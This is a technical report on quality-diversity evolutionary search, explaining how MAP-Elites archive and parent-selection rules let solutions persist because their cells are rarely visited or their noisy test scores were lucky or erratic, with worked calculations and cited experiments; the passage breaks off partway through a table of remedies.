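# How archive and parent-selection rules favour persistence in open-ended search

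## How an archive decides what survives and what reproduces

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that find good designs by varying earlier ones and testing the results. For instance, an engineer who wants a six-legged robot to walk writes one program that turns a list of numbers into leg movements and another that measures how well the robot walks. The search starts from random lists and repeats a loop that can run millions of times. In each round, it chooses a solution it already holds, called the parent, and copies it with small random changes. It then runs the copy, records a score, and either adds the copy to its store of solutions or discards it. Adding a copy may require removing another solution if the store is full or has room for only one solution of each kind.

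Traditional evolutionary search tends to converge on one answer or a few similar ones. Open-ended search aims to keep producing new kinds of solution, and it stores earlier solutions in an archive that it consults or breeds from. Novelty search, one of the best-known examples, rewards behaviour unlike anything in the archive. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that must cross them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code.

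Many of these methods belong to quality-diversity (QD) search, which looks for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) explains that each test in QD search yields a score for how well the solution does the task and a descriptor, a few measured features of how the solution does it. For the walking robot, the descriptor might be where the robot ends up. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which divides the range of possible descriptors into cells and keeps one solution in each. A new solution replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher.

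A solution can last in such an archive because it is good, because few new solutions land in its cell, or because a lucky test gave it a score that later solutions cannot match.

### Why a search keeps more than its best solution

The case for archives starts from deception, where the way to a goal begins with a move that looks like a step backwards. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers pull apart and loosens only when they push together. A search that rewards only progress towards the goal discards such moves and so loses any later solution that depends on them. A stepping stone is a solution that matters because better ones descend from it.

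Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends run close to the exit. Search that scored each robot by its final distance from the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for search with random scores and 39 for novelty search. Novelty search scored a robot by how far its finishing point lay from those of its nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population, regardless of its distance from the exit. A robot that had wandered away from the exit into an empty corridor therefore still produced offspring.

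Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) traced a picture of a skull back through 74 generations of ancestors that included a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. They then gave Picbreeder's algorithm several of the site's images as explicit targets. The algorithm failed to reach the more complex ones, and it reached the simpler ones only with much larger networks than the originals had needed.

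Lineages in MAP-Elites take similar detours. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen incumbents and found that the lineages often crossed many distant regions of the map. Four is a small sample, but Mouret and Clune report that another study found the same pattern in a different domain.

### Admission, retention, displacement and parent selection

These algorithms have four rules that can change independently, though descriptions often fail to separate them. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) divides any QD algorithm into a container, which gathers solutions into a collection, and a selection operator, which picks the ones to vary. The container's work can be divided further into admission, a new solution's entry into the archive; retention, its continued presence there; and displacement, its removal because of a newcomer, a re-test or an age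 limit. The selection operator handles parent selection, deciding which stored solutions produce offspring.

The traits that help a solution enter an archive may not be the ones that help it stay. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) studied an archive that re-ranks all its members at every update, so an incumbent can lose its place because of an event anywhere in descriptor space. Parents with short ancestries were more likely to have offspring that entered the archive, while parents with long ancestries were more likely to have offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later.

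Early QD archives show how strongly the displacement rule alone can affect which solutions survive. Cully and Demiris recount that in the original version of Novelty Search with Local Competition, the archive took only the first solution of each type, so a better one found later could not enter. A successor algorithm let a better newcomer remove its nearest neighbour. Scores rose, but the archive gradually lost solutions at the edge of descriptor space. High scores were easier to reach in the middle, and solutions there replaced slightly worse but more unusual ones at the edge. Cully and Demiris's rule lets a newcomer replace its nearest neighbour only if it keeps a minimum distance from the second nearest, and only if its gain in quality or novelty outweighs any loss in the other. With that rule, the archive matched a grid for coverage and quality.

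Some changes to an archive's rules have less effect. Lehman and Stanley replaced their permanent archive with a queue of 250 entries that, once full, overwrote its oldest entry with each new one. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in all 40 runs and took about as long as before. But that archive served only as a record for comparison, and parents came from a separate population. In MAP-Elites, parents come from the archive, so a solution that is removed can have no more offspring.

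### How many offspring a member leaves

A single sum brings the four rules together. Suppose the search picks one parent at each time step *t*. The expected number of offspring that member *i* places in the archive is

E[admitted offspring of *i*] = Σₜ P(*i* still held at *t*) × P(*i* chosen as parent at *t*) × P(its offspring is admitted at *t*)

The second probability is conditional on the archive still holding *i*, and the third on the search having chosen *i*. The sum runs over every step after *i* enters the archive.

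The rules for retention and displacement set the first factor, survival. The parent-selection rule sets the second, the chance of being chosen as a parent. MAP-Elites draws parents uniformly, so this chance is one divided by the number of stored solutions for every member, and it shrinks as the archive fills. The third factor, the chance that offspring are admitted, depends on the admission rule and on the solution itself. Some solutions produce varied offspring that fill empty cells, a tendency researchers call evolvability, while others mostly produce near-copies that fail to outperform the solutions already stored.

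In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 members, suppose the search picks one parent uniformly at random at each step, and 5% of every member's offspring gain admission. A member that stays for 20,000 steps will, on average, be a parent 20 times and leave one admitted offspring. A member that stays for 4,000 steps will leave an average of 0.2, and would need an admission rate of 25% to match the longer-lived member. Both have the same chance of being picked at every step when both are present, but uniform selection doesn't guarantee equal reproduction, because the longer-lived member is in five times as many draws.

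The timing of a solution's stay in the archive also matters. If scores are exact and only a higher-scoring solution can replace a cell's occupant, the score needed to enter that cell never drops, so the same offspring has a better chance of getting in early in a run than late.

Demographers use the same arithmetic. *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis* gives the net reproductive rate as the chance of surviving to each age multiplied by the rate of reproduction at that age, summed over a lifetime. In that analysis, no single number of offspring sums up a parent's success when offspring come in several types. The same limit applies to archives. One new solution may enter a cell with little competition and reproduce for the rest of the run while another is replaced within minutes, but the sum counts each as one offspring. It measures only the first generation of a lineage (a solution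 and its chain of descendants).

### Persistence pressure

Two solutions can serve the designer's objective equally well but stay in the archive for very different lengths of time. This report calls the cause persistence pressure. As a working definition, a trait is under persistence pressure if, among solutions of equal true value, it increases the time that a solution or its descendants stay in the archive. True value is how well a solution serves the designer's objective, without measurement error. The archive has access only to the recorded score, which can differ from true value.

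The definition includes descendants because a lineage can outlast each of its members. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* defends a similar view in biology, that the important difference between lineages is whether they survive, however many members they have. A rule that removes every solution at a fixed age cannot favour long-lived individuals, but it can still favour some lineages over others.

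The words "at equal true value" distinguish persistence pressure from ordinary selection on score. When a faster gait outlasts a slower one because it is faster, the archive is working as intended. Persistence pressure is present when two gaits are equally fast but one outlasts the other because of some other trait, such as a test that happened to go well or a cell where few newcomers land.

In a large archive, some solutions will last a long time only because no strong challenger happened to appear, just as a biological trait can spread by drift without giving any advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports Roberta Millstein's description of selection as a discriminate sampling process. The same test applies to an archive, where the trait has to affect which solutions stay. *From episodes to populations* makes this point about persistence instead of fitness,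 since a trait can become linked to persistence only where persistence differs with the trait. One long-lived solution is therefore weak evidence of selection. Better evidence has to come from averages over many solutions and runs, ideally compared with a neutral control in which the trait cannot affect survival. For example, chance determines which solution gets a lucky test, but if erratic solutions as a class outlast steady ones of the same true value, the archive's rule is the cause.

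A trait can correlate with survival without causing it. The philosopher Elliott Sober's selection toy, which *From Toys to Games* (2016) discusses, is a container of balls with internal sieves that let only the smallest through. The smallest balls happen to be green, so green balls collect at the bottom even though the sieves sort only by size. The surest way to find out whether a trait shared by long-lived solutions helped them survive is to change the trait, or the archive or parent-selection rule, and see whether survival changes too.

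Persistence pressure does not require solutions to have any drive to survive. A gait is a list of numbers with no information about the archive that stores it. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) examines an even simpler case proposed by the biologist W. Ford Doolittle, in which a population of potentially immortal things neither reproduce nor compete. If some acquire changes that make them less likely to perish, they will make up a growing share of what remains. Hermida and Okasha accept this as a form of natural selection, though they note that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction a pale analogue of the Darwinian process. They do not extend the argument to a population of one, which has nothing to select among. An archive of many solutions has several to select among, and where it also supplies the parents, solutions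 that survive longer also have more offspring.

### Keeping low scorers on purpose

Stepping-stone archives are designed to keep solutions of low merit. One ancestor of the skull, for example, looked like a dish and had no merit as a skull. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains that stepping stones may not resemble the final solution and nobody knows in advance which solutions they are, so the search preserves diverse behaviours in the hope of including them. The results often support this rationale. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists experiments, from virtual creatures to routing puzzles, in which QD search found a better solution than methods that searched only for the best one.

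A search may keep and reuse a solution without gaining anything from it. *Loreley* (Chen, 2026) compared three search policies for coding agents trying to speed up Zstandard, a widely used data-compression program. Each policy got 48 attempts, and the comparison was repeated seven times. In four of the seven quality-diversity (QD) runs, the final winner descended from a version that a keep-only-the-best rule would have dropped. Yet the QD winners were 0.135% behind those of a policy that always edited the current best version, a difference well within the uncertainty. Seven short searches on one program cannot rule out a modest or longer-term benefit, but they do show that a winner's ancestry is weak evidence for the archive's value.

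Retaining more solutions can also hurt the search. Cully and Demiris cite experiments in which periodically cutting a MAP-Elites archive down to ten solutions raised the number of filled cells by 20% and average quality by 50% in some set-ups. No finite archive can keep everything, so it matters which low-merit solutions a rule keeps and whether the designer would have chosen them. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, a robot could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. These robots were also low-merit solutions, but not ones a designer would want to keep. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 for search by distance.

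A designer cannot vet every stepping stone, and would not need an archive if they could. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) goes part of the way by having novelty search gather candidates and people judge which look promising. For most archives, the designer has to judge kinds of solution rather than individual ones. For example, a designer may not know whether a particular sideways gait will lead anywhere, but can still be sure that a lucky test result is a bad reason to keep it.

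Keeping solutions for a bad reason can make the best solution worse, reduce coverage of descriptor space, or lower the QD-score, which is the sum of the scores of everything in the archive. For any archive, we can therefore ask what it preserves, which rule preserves it, and how much that hurts performance on the objective.

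## MAP-Elites with exact scores: solutions in rarely visited cells last longest

In MAP-Elites, a solution leaves the archive only when a better one lands in its cell, which makes MAP-Elites the simplest case of persistence pressure. When scores are exact, repeated tests of a solution always agree, so no solution can survive on a lucky result. Some can still survive because few challengers reach their cells. Noisy scores give solutions further ways to last.

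### The algorithm step by step

The designer first chooses a performance measure, the features that make up the descriptor, and the number of intervals for each feature. Mouret and Clune, for example, evolved simulated soft robots and scored them by the distance they covered in ten seconds. The two features were how much of the robot was made of a stiff, bone-like material and how much of the available space its body filled. With 128 intervals for each feature, the grid had 16,384 cells.

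The search then works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in one cell, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random, giving every occupied cell the same chance.
3. Copy the solution in that cell with random changes, sometimes mixing in parts of another solution.
4. Test the copy to find its score and descriptor.
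5. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there whatever its score. If the cell already has an incumbent, replace it only if the copy scores higher. Otherwise, discard the copy.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A solution's offspring can land in any cell, so it may compete with the incumbent there instead of with its parent. In practice, offspring tend to land near their parents. When Mouret and Clune sampled incumbents from another experiment, most had parents from the same region of the map, and none had a parent more than halfway across it.

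Versions of the algorithm treat ties differently. In Mouret and Clune's description, a new solution must score higher than the cell's current one to replace it. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) uses the same rule, but *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies a version in which an equal score is enough. The difference is large on problems where many solutions score the same. If every solution in a cell has the same score, requiring a higher score keeps the first arrival forever, while accepting an equal score replaces the current solution every time a new one lands in the cell.

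Mouret and Clune argue that the selection pressure in MAP-Elites is "quite easy to intuit". Each solution competes only with the occupant of its cell, and every incumbent has the same chance of becoming a parent, so only the number of full cells and their occupants' scores change over time. Novelty search with local competition is harder to follow because it compares a solution's performance with that of its 15 nearest neighbours, ranks those relative scores across the whole population, and rewards distance from the neighbours. A region that is sparse early in the run can become crowded later, which makes it hard to predict where the search will concentrate.

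The argument is sound for parent selection, but survival in MAP-Elites is harder to predict because it depends on how often competing solutions reach each cell, which no one can work out from the rules alone.

### How long an incumbent stays

Suppose that challengers reach a cell at an average rate of *h* per iteration and that a share *q* of them outscore the incumbent. The incumbent's chance of losing its place in any one iteration is then *hq*, which gives

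expected stay = 1 / (*hq*) iterations

If the archive has *N* occupied cells and the search draws one parent per iteration, it will select the incumbent as a parent 1 / (*Nhq*) times on average.

In a hypothetical archive with 1,000 occupied cells, suppose 5% of challengers win (*q* = 0.05). If every offspring lands in one of those cells, the average cell receives a challenger once every 1,000 iterations. In a cell that receives challengers ten times as often as average (*h* = 0.01), an incumbent lasts 2,000 iterations on average and becomes a parent about twice. In a cell that receives them a tenth as often as average (*h* = 0.0001), an incumbent lasts 200,000 iterations on average and becomes a parent about 200 times. If the two incumbents are equally valuable to the designer, this hundredfold difference is entirely due to persistence pressure.

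The formula assumes that *h* and *q* stay constant while the incumbent holds its cell, but both change in a real run. *h* rises as nearby cells fill and produce more challengers, and falls as the archive grows and each neighbour is selected as a parent less often. Better parents may produce stronger challengers, which raises *q*. But *q* falls whenever a better solution takes over the cell, because the next challenger must beat a higher score.

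This fall in *q* can offset the effect of traffic. Suppose challengers' scores in both cells are independent draws from the same fixed distribution. After 100,000 iterations, the busy cell has received about 1,000 solutions and the quiet one about 10. The next arrival has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the best so far in the busy cell, and a 1 in 11 chance in the quiet cell. Multiplying these chances by the arrival rates gives both incumbents roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of removal per iteration.

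The two incumbents are now about equally likely to be replaced, although the one in the busy cell is the best of 1,000 solutions and the other is the best of only 10. A typical best-of-10 solution would last around 1,100 iterations in the busy cell, compared with 110,000 in the rarely visited one. We therefore can't tell from an incumbent's age alone whether it has lasted because it is good or because its cell is rarely visited.

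*Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) records when incumbents arrived, which is rare. The researchers used MAP-Elites to evolve synthetic sounds, with a cell for each category in an automatic sound classifier. In runs of 300,000 iterations with their simpler sound generator, the final incumbents dated from roughly iterations 150,000 to 250,000, so they were roughly 50,000 to 150,000 iterations old when the search stopped. With a richer generator, new incumbents arrived more gradually throughout the second half. So the way a program builds its solutions can change turnover even when the replacement rule stays the same. But these runs don't test the formula, because the search picked parents less often from cells that had produced few innovations, and a single sound could win many cells at once.

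### How cell design directs the challengers

The traffic into a cell is the sum of what every possible parent sends there:

*h* = Σⱼ (1/*N*) × P(an offspring of parent *j* lands in the cell)

The designer influences this sum by choosing the features, cell sizes and cell boundaries. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard benchmark, linear projection, that shows the effect of the features clearly. The benchmark's descriptor maps most possible solutions to the middle of the grid, so random changes seldom produce a solution near the edge. An incumbent at the edge therefore has few challengers, whatever its score.

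Moving the boundaries can spread visits more evenly across cells. Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, evolved decks for the card game Hearthstone and described each by the average and variance of its cards' costs. They placed the boundaries at percentiles of the decks found so far, rather than at equal intervals, and redrew them after every 100 decks. Common kinds of deck therefore had narrower cells than rare kinds. Some cells could still be visited more than others, because the method balances each feature separately, not their combinations. Redrawing a boundary can also put two incumbents in the same cell, which can keep only one.

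Solutions last longer in smaller cells. If every cell is split into four, each new cell receives about a quarter as many candidates, so at the same *q* its incumbent lasts about four times as long. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes a trade-off in which too many cells weaken selection and reduce quality, while too few strengthen selection and reduce diversity. In *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, Samuelsen and Glette (2018) compared grids of 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 cells on four simulated robots, with 20,000 tests per run. Finer grids tended to have slightly worse coverage and average scores, but the coarsest grid had especially poor coverage on one robot.

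Large cells have a less obvious drawback, which Bossek and Sudholt analysed mathematically. Their solutions are strings of *n* zeros and ones, and the descriptor is the number of ones. Suppose the score is also the number of ones and each cell covers five values, such as 0–4 or 5–9. The cell for 5–9 will eventually hold a string with nine ones, the best score available there. A mutation must then remove at least five ones at once to reach the cell for 0–4. A string with five ones would need to lose only one, but the replacement rule keeps the string with nine instead. The string that is hardest to replace is therefore the least likely to produce a solution for the next cell. The expected time to fill the grid is of order *n*² log *n* with a separate cell for every number of ones, and of order *n*⁶ with five values per cell.

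Adding features makes it harder to choose a good cell size. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) explains that either the number of cells or their volume must grow exponentially with the number of features, and proposes a method without cells. Another method fixes the number of cells in advance, gives each a centre point, and assigns every solution to the nearest centre. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a system that evolves computer programs, compared this layout with a regular grid and with a single pool in which a newcomer had only to beat the worst member. The centre-point layout had the best average score and used its samples most efficiently.

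### When protection from competition helps

A rarely visited cell is useful if the designer wants the kind of solution it holds. Someone who wants the fastest robot at every level of bone content has good reason to keep a slow robot with a lot of bone, since a faster one with less bone is no substitute.

Protection can also help a search find the single best solution. Bossek and Sudholt consider problems where changing any zero in a string to a one, while leaving the rest alone, always improves the score, so the best string is all ones. A simple evolutionary search that keeps only one solution can still take exponential time on some of these problems, because mutations that change many positions at once can produce a string that scores higher but has fewer ones, which the search then accepts. MAP-Elites with a cell for every number of ones needs an expected time of order *n*² log *n* for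 strings of length *n*, because it stores the first string it finds with each number of ones, regardless of score.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* proves a similar result for set cover, the problem of choosing sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all *m* elements. The archive has a cell for every possible number of elements covered, so a partial cover is compared only with others that cover the same number. MAP-Elites can build a complete cover from these partial ones, with a total weight at most about ln *m* + 1 times the minimum. No efficient algorithm can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor unless P = NP.

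Both proofs need a descriptor that tracks progress on the problem. Bossek and Sudholt note that their proof for scores that depend only on the number of ones fails if zero and one swap meanings at selected positions. When a descriptor is unrelated to anything the designer values, its cells still protect the solutions in them, and a poor solution in a rarely visited cell is as likely to become a parent as the best solution in the archive.

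Solutions in rarely visited cells take up more of the search as the archive fills. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues expect uniform sampling to be ineffective in large collections because each member's chance of selection shrinks, though they also report that it works surprisingly well in practice. Bossek and Sudholt's proof shows how the search comes to fill new cells more slowly. By the time it approaches the last empty cells, a large share of the others may already be full, so the solution best placed to advance is only one of many possible parents.

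A larger archive doesn't by itself change how many turns an incumbent gets. If the number of occupied cells doubles, the average cell receives half as many challengers per iteration, so *N* × *h* stays the same on average. But an incumbent takes twice as many iterations to get the same number of turns, so weak incumbents survive longer throughout the archive.

In Mouret and Clune's soft-robot experiments, MAP-Elites spread its tests over thousands of cells, while two conventional evolutionary searches concentrated theirs on far fewer. As a result, MAP-Elites fell further short of the best known scores in the cells it filled than the other searches did in theirs. However, it covered much more of the grid, and its best robot was not significantly different from theirs. The comparison used only five to eight completed runs per method. Choosing parents differently may help. In *Monte Carlo Elites*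 (2021), favouring new or rarely chosen incumbents improved on uniform selection by every measure.

### A threshold that controls displacement

In ordinary MAP-Elites, the incumbent's score is also the score that a newcomer has to beat. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, separated the two in an algorithm called CMA-MAE. Each cell *e* has an acceptance threshold *tₑ*, which starts at a minimum set by the designer. A newcomer with score *f* replaces the incumbent if *f* is above the threshold, and the threshold then rises:

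*tₑ* ← (1 − α)*tₑ* + α*f*

The learning rate α determines how fast displacement becomes harder:

- **α = 1:** The threshold equals the incumbent's score, as in ordinary MAP-Elites.
- **α = 0:** The threshold never rises, so any newcomer above the minimum replaces the incumbent, however good the incumbent is.
- **α = 0.01:** The threshold moves 1% of the way towards each accepted score. If it starts at 0, a solution that scores 90 raises it to only 0.9, and a later solution with a score of 1 can take its place. The cell would have to accept 69 solutions with scores of 90 before the threshold reached 45.

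A lower threshold raises *q* in the formula for an incumbent's stay, so the incumbent leaves sooner at any given level of traffic. But the archive can then lose its best solutions, and *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) notes that programs using this method must keep a separate record of them.

CMA-MAE also uses the thresholds to steer its search. It samples many solutions around a moving point and shifts that point towards those that beat their thresholds by the most. It restarts from a random member of the archive only when this local search converges, rather than drawing a new parent at every iteration.

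Suppose five solutions in a row, each scoring 100, land in a cell whose threshold starts at 0. With α = 1, they count as improvements of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the search quickly moves away. With α = 0.5, the improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search is likely to stay longer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also prove that when all scores are equal and α is between 0 and 1, the search moves towards the cells it has visited least, which sends more challengers to those cells.

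Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared five learning rates on a grid of 100×100 cells. They used a robot arm and three versions of linear projection, one with a smooth scoring function, one with many local peaks, and one with a wide flat region. The table gives the average QD-score after 10,000 iterations, adjusted for the number of cells.

| Learning rate α | Smooth | Many peaks | Flat region | Robot arm |
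|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.82 | 5.33 | 19.49 | 65.91 |
| 0.001 | 62.65 | 47.87 | 77.60 | 78.63 |
| 0.01 | 64.86 | 52.65 | 79.27 | 79.03 |
| 0.1 | 60.42 | 48.74 | 83.21 | 78.74 |
| 1 | 37.01 | 37.86 | 34.00 | 75.94 |

All three intermediate rates beat both extremes on every problem. On the smooth version, coverage was 6% at α = 0, 83% at α = 0.01 and 44% at α = 1, compared with 51% for ordinary MAP-Elites. The gain on the robot arm was much smaller, partly because the arm can reach only about 80% of the cells and the search at α = 1 already covered 76%.

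The best learning rate depends on the size of the cells. On a grid with four times as many cells, each cell receives about a quarter of the arrivals, so its threshold must rise about four times as fast per accepted solution. Fontaine and Nikolaidis derive the conversion α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)ʳ for a grid with *r* times as many cells. A rate of 0.01 on a 100×100 grid becomes 0.0394 on a 200×200 grid. With this adjustment, CMA-MAE performed about equally well across 25 grid sizes. MAP-Elites did worse on finer grids, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute to the larger number of incumbents it had to choose from.

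These experiments do not show how much of the benefit came from easier displacement, because changing α also changes where the search goes. Tjanaka and colleagues' newer algorithm, Discount Model Search, helps separate the two effects because its archive follows the strict MAP-Elites rule, in which only a higher score displaces an incumbent. A neural network estimates a gradually rising threshold at every point in descriptor space, and the algorithm uses this threshold only to steer the search. On the smooth version of linear projection with two features, it covered 96% of the cells, compared with 81% for CMA-MAE. Strict replacement can therefore achieve high coverage, and CMA-MAE's advantage over MAP-Elites may come more from steering than from easier displacement.

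The gap was far wider with ten features. The archive still had 10,000 cells, but CMA-MAE's coverage dropped to 7% and MAP-Elites' coverage fell from 51% to 2%, while Discount Model Search covered 89%. Each cell now spanned such a large region that the 540 solutions CMA-MAE sampled per iteration eventually landed in only about 30 cells. All the solutions in a cell had the same threshold, so CMA-MAE could not identify which were closer to unexplored regions.

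## MAP-Elites with noisy scores: lucky and erratic solutions are hard to displace

In many tests, the same solution can get a different score each time and may even land in a different cell. For example, a simulated robot may start each trial with its joints in slightly different positions, or a sensor may misread a real robot's speed. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, describe each solution by a range of possible scores and descriptors, from which a single test draws one value of each. MAP-Elites stores that draw and never repeats the test, so a recorded score can stay wrong for the rest of the run.

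### How one lucky test protects an incumbent

Suppose 100 solutions of equal true value land in the same cell during a run, and each score includes a random Gaussian error with mean zero. MAP-Elites keeps the solution with the highest score, which here is the one with the most favourable error. On average, that error raises the score about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value.

A challenger whose true score is one standard deviation above the incumbent's would always win if scores were exact. With noisy scores, it wins only if its own error is above about 1.5 standard deviations, which happens 6.6% of the time. After 1,000 equally good candidates instead of 100, the incumbent's recorded score is about 3.2 standard deviations too high, and the same challenger wins about 1.3% of the time. These percentages assume that the incumbent had exactly average luck. Averaging over the range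 of luck it could have had gives 8.2% and 1.7%.

Even if every later challenger were this much better, the incumbent would survive an average of about 14 challengers in the first case and 79 in the second. The challenger that finally wins will usually have been lucky too. In the first case, it is only one standard deviation better than the old solutions, but its recorded score is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above their true value. The next challenger therefore has to beat about 2.9 on average, rather than 2.5. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe the same escalation, in which only even luckier solutions can displace the lucky ones.

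When scores are noisy, heavy traffic therefore makes a cell more likely to keep a candidate whose score is inflated by error. The best of 1,000 candidates in a busy cell is still likely to be better than the best of 10 in a quiet one, but there are also 100 times as many chances for a large error to raise the top score. A high score mostly reflects true value if the candidates differ greatly and the noise is small, but mostly reflects luck if the candidates are nearly equal.

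Errors in the descriptor can be even harder to undo. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a sensor that wrongly records a four-legged gait as three-legged. The gait takes a cell meant for three-legged walking, and no genuine three-legged gait is fast enough to displace it, so the archive loses the kind of solution the designer wanted there.

In *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019) found that this damage can build up during a run. They added random errors to the scores and descriptors of a standard mathematical test function, then used the true values to move each incumbent to its correct cell. The corrected archives filled fewer cells and had lower total quality as the runs went on. Every solution was equally noisy, so luck alone was enough to cause the decline, though they repeated each experiment only three times.

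### Erratic solutions reach cells that steady ones miss

Every candidate in the example above had the same chance of a lucky test, but some solutions are more erratic than others. Flageat and Cully point out that if the wrong leg starts too high, a hopping robot is more likely to fall than one that uses both legs equally. This tendency is a trait of the gait, so offspring can inherit it and an archive's rules can select for it.

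Suppose two solutions land in the same place on average, and the nearest edge of an empty cell is 3 units away. The steady solution's results have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the erratic one's have a standard deviation of 2. The steady solution lands beyond that edge in 0.13% of tests and the erratic one in 6.7%, about 50 times as often. If the search tests 100 near-copies of each, the chance that at least one lands beyond the edge is about 13% for the steady kind and 99.9% for the erratic kind.

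Few solutions land in hard-to-reach cells, so an erratic one that does can stay there for much of the run. An erratic lineage can also spread over several cells, which gives it more chances to supply parents.

Solutions with erratic scores have a similar advantage. When the incumbent's score is 2.5 standard deviations above its true value, a challenger of equal true value replaces it 0.6% of the time. A challenger with the same average score but twice the standard deviation replaces it 10.5% of the time.

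A designer who cares only about average performance would value the steady and erratic solutions equally, so the erratic one's longer stay in the archive is pure persistence pressure. The effect is worse if the designer needs a robot to do the same thing every time, because the erratic solution is then worth less but still stays longer.

Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues suggested this bias in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), after evolving controllers for simulated drone swarms. The descriptor measured how often the drones revisited each part of an area, how much ground their communication network covered, and how much their estimates of a radio transmitter's position varied. All three features were noisy, but the score, which rewarded gentle movement, was exact because it was calculated directly from the controller's parameters. A lucky simulation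 could therefore put a controller in the wrong cell but couldn't inflate its score.

With one simulation per controller, MAP-Elites filled 2,937 cells. When Engebraaten and colleagues re-tested every controller 100 times and rebuilt the archive, only 700 cells were still full. With 5 simulations per controller, the count fell from 1,957 to 724, and with 10 it fell from 1,841 to 743. The extra simulations thus removed about a thousand false entries but added at most 43 full cells to the rebuilt archive.

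This shrinkage shows that many controllers were in the wrong cells. It doesn't show that the archive favoured erratic ones, since it could also happen if every controller were equally noisy. Engebraaten and colleagues based their suggestion on a smaller set of controllers, which they simulated 1,000 times each. Many of these held cells at the very edge of the range of results they could produce. But equally noisy controllers could also show that pattern, because MAP-Elites is more likely to keep an unusual result than an ordinary one. The drone study therefore makes the bias plausible but doesn't establish it.

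### MAP-Elites archives after hundreds of re-tests

Flageat and Cully provided stronger evidence in 2023 by comparing MAP-Elites with several methods designed for noise. Their four simulated tasks used a robot arm, a six-legged robot, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Ant. On the first two, they added the same amount of noise to every solution's results. On Walker and Ant, they varied the joints' starting positions and speeds, so some gaits could be more consistent than others. They ran each method 10 times per task at each budget it could use, from 256 to 16,384 tests per generation (one round of the search).

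To correct each final archive, they re-tested every solution 512 times, took the median score and descriptor, and placed the solutions in an empty archive using the usual MAP-Elites rule. They then calculated the QD-score of this corrected archive.

On Walker, MAP-Elites had a lower corrected QD-score than a version that generated new random solutions every generation instead of breeding from its archive, and used the MAP-Elites rule only to store them. Flageat and Cully conclude that many of the solutions MAP-Elites kept were mediocre but lucky. MAP-Elites varies solutions it already holds, so it keeps testing near-copies until one gets a lucky result. The gap between recorded and corrected QD-scores was consistently widest for MAP-Elites, although on Ant the random version was not significantly better.

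They also measured how consistently each solution reproduced its descriptor on Walker and Ant. MAP-Elites and the random version generally scored lower than the methods designed for noise, except one that tested every new solution a fixed number of times. The measure adds up the consistency of all the solutions in an archive, so an archive can score low because its solutions are erratic or because it contains few solutions.

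Two methods that repeatedly re-tested their incumbents had significantly higher consistency scores than MAP-Elites on both tasks. This is better evidence of a bias towards erratic solutions than the drone study offers, because changing the rule also changed which solutions survived. It still isn't a clean test, because the methods also differed in how many new solutions they tried, and the experiment did not vary the spread of a solution's scores while holding their average constant.

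Comparisons that use uncorrected scores can be misleading. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) tested each solution only once because of limited computing power. On a hopping robot, MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score than one of their methods, but the solutions MAP-Elites found were less robust.

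### Five remedies and their costs

A designer can test newcomers more thoroughly, re-test incumbents, or let newcomers replace incumbents that score higher. The table shows how five methods combine these options, using the settings in Flageat and colleagues' 2025 paper. The last method, Extract-ME, is their own.

| Method | Initial tests per newcomer | Solutions kept per cell | What can remove an incumbent | Re-tests of incumbents |
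|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | 1 | A higher single score | None |
| Fixed repeated sampling | 32 | 1 | A higher average score | None |
| Adaptive sampling | 1, then more if needed | 8 | A higher average over as many tests, or its own re-tests | When a challenger loses |
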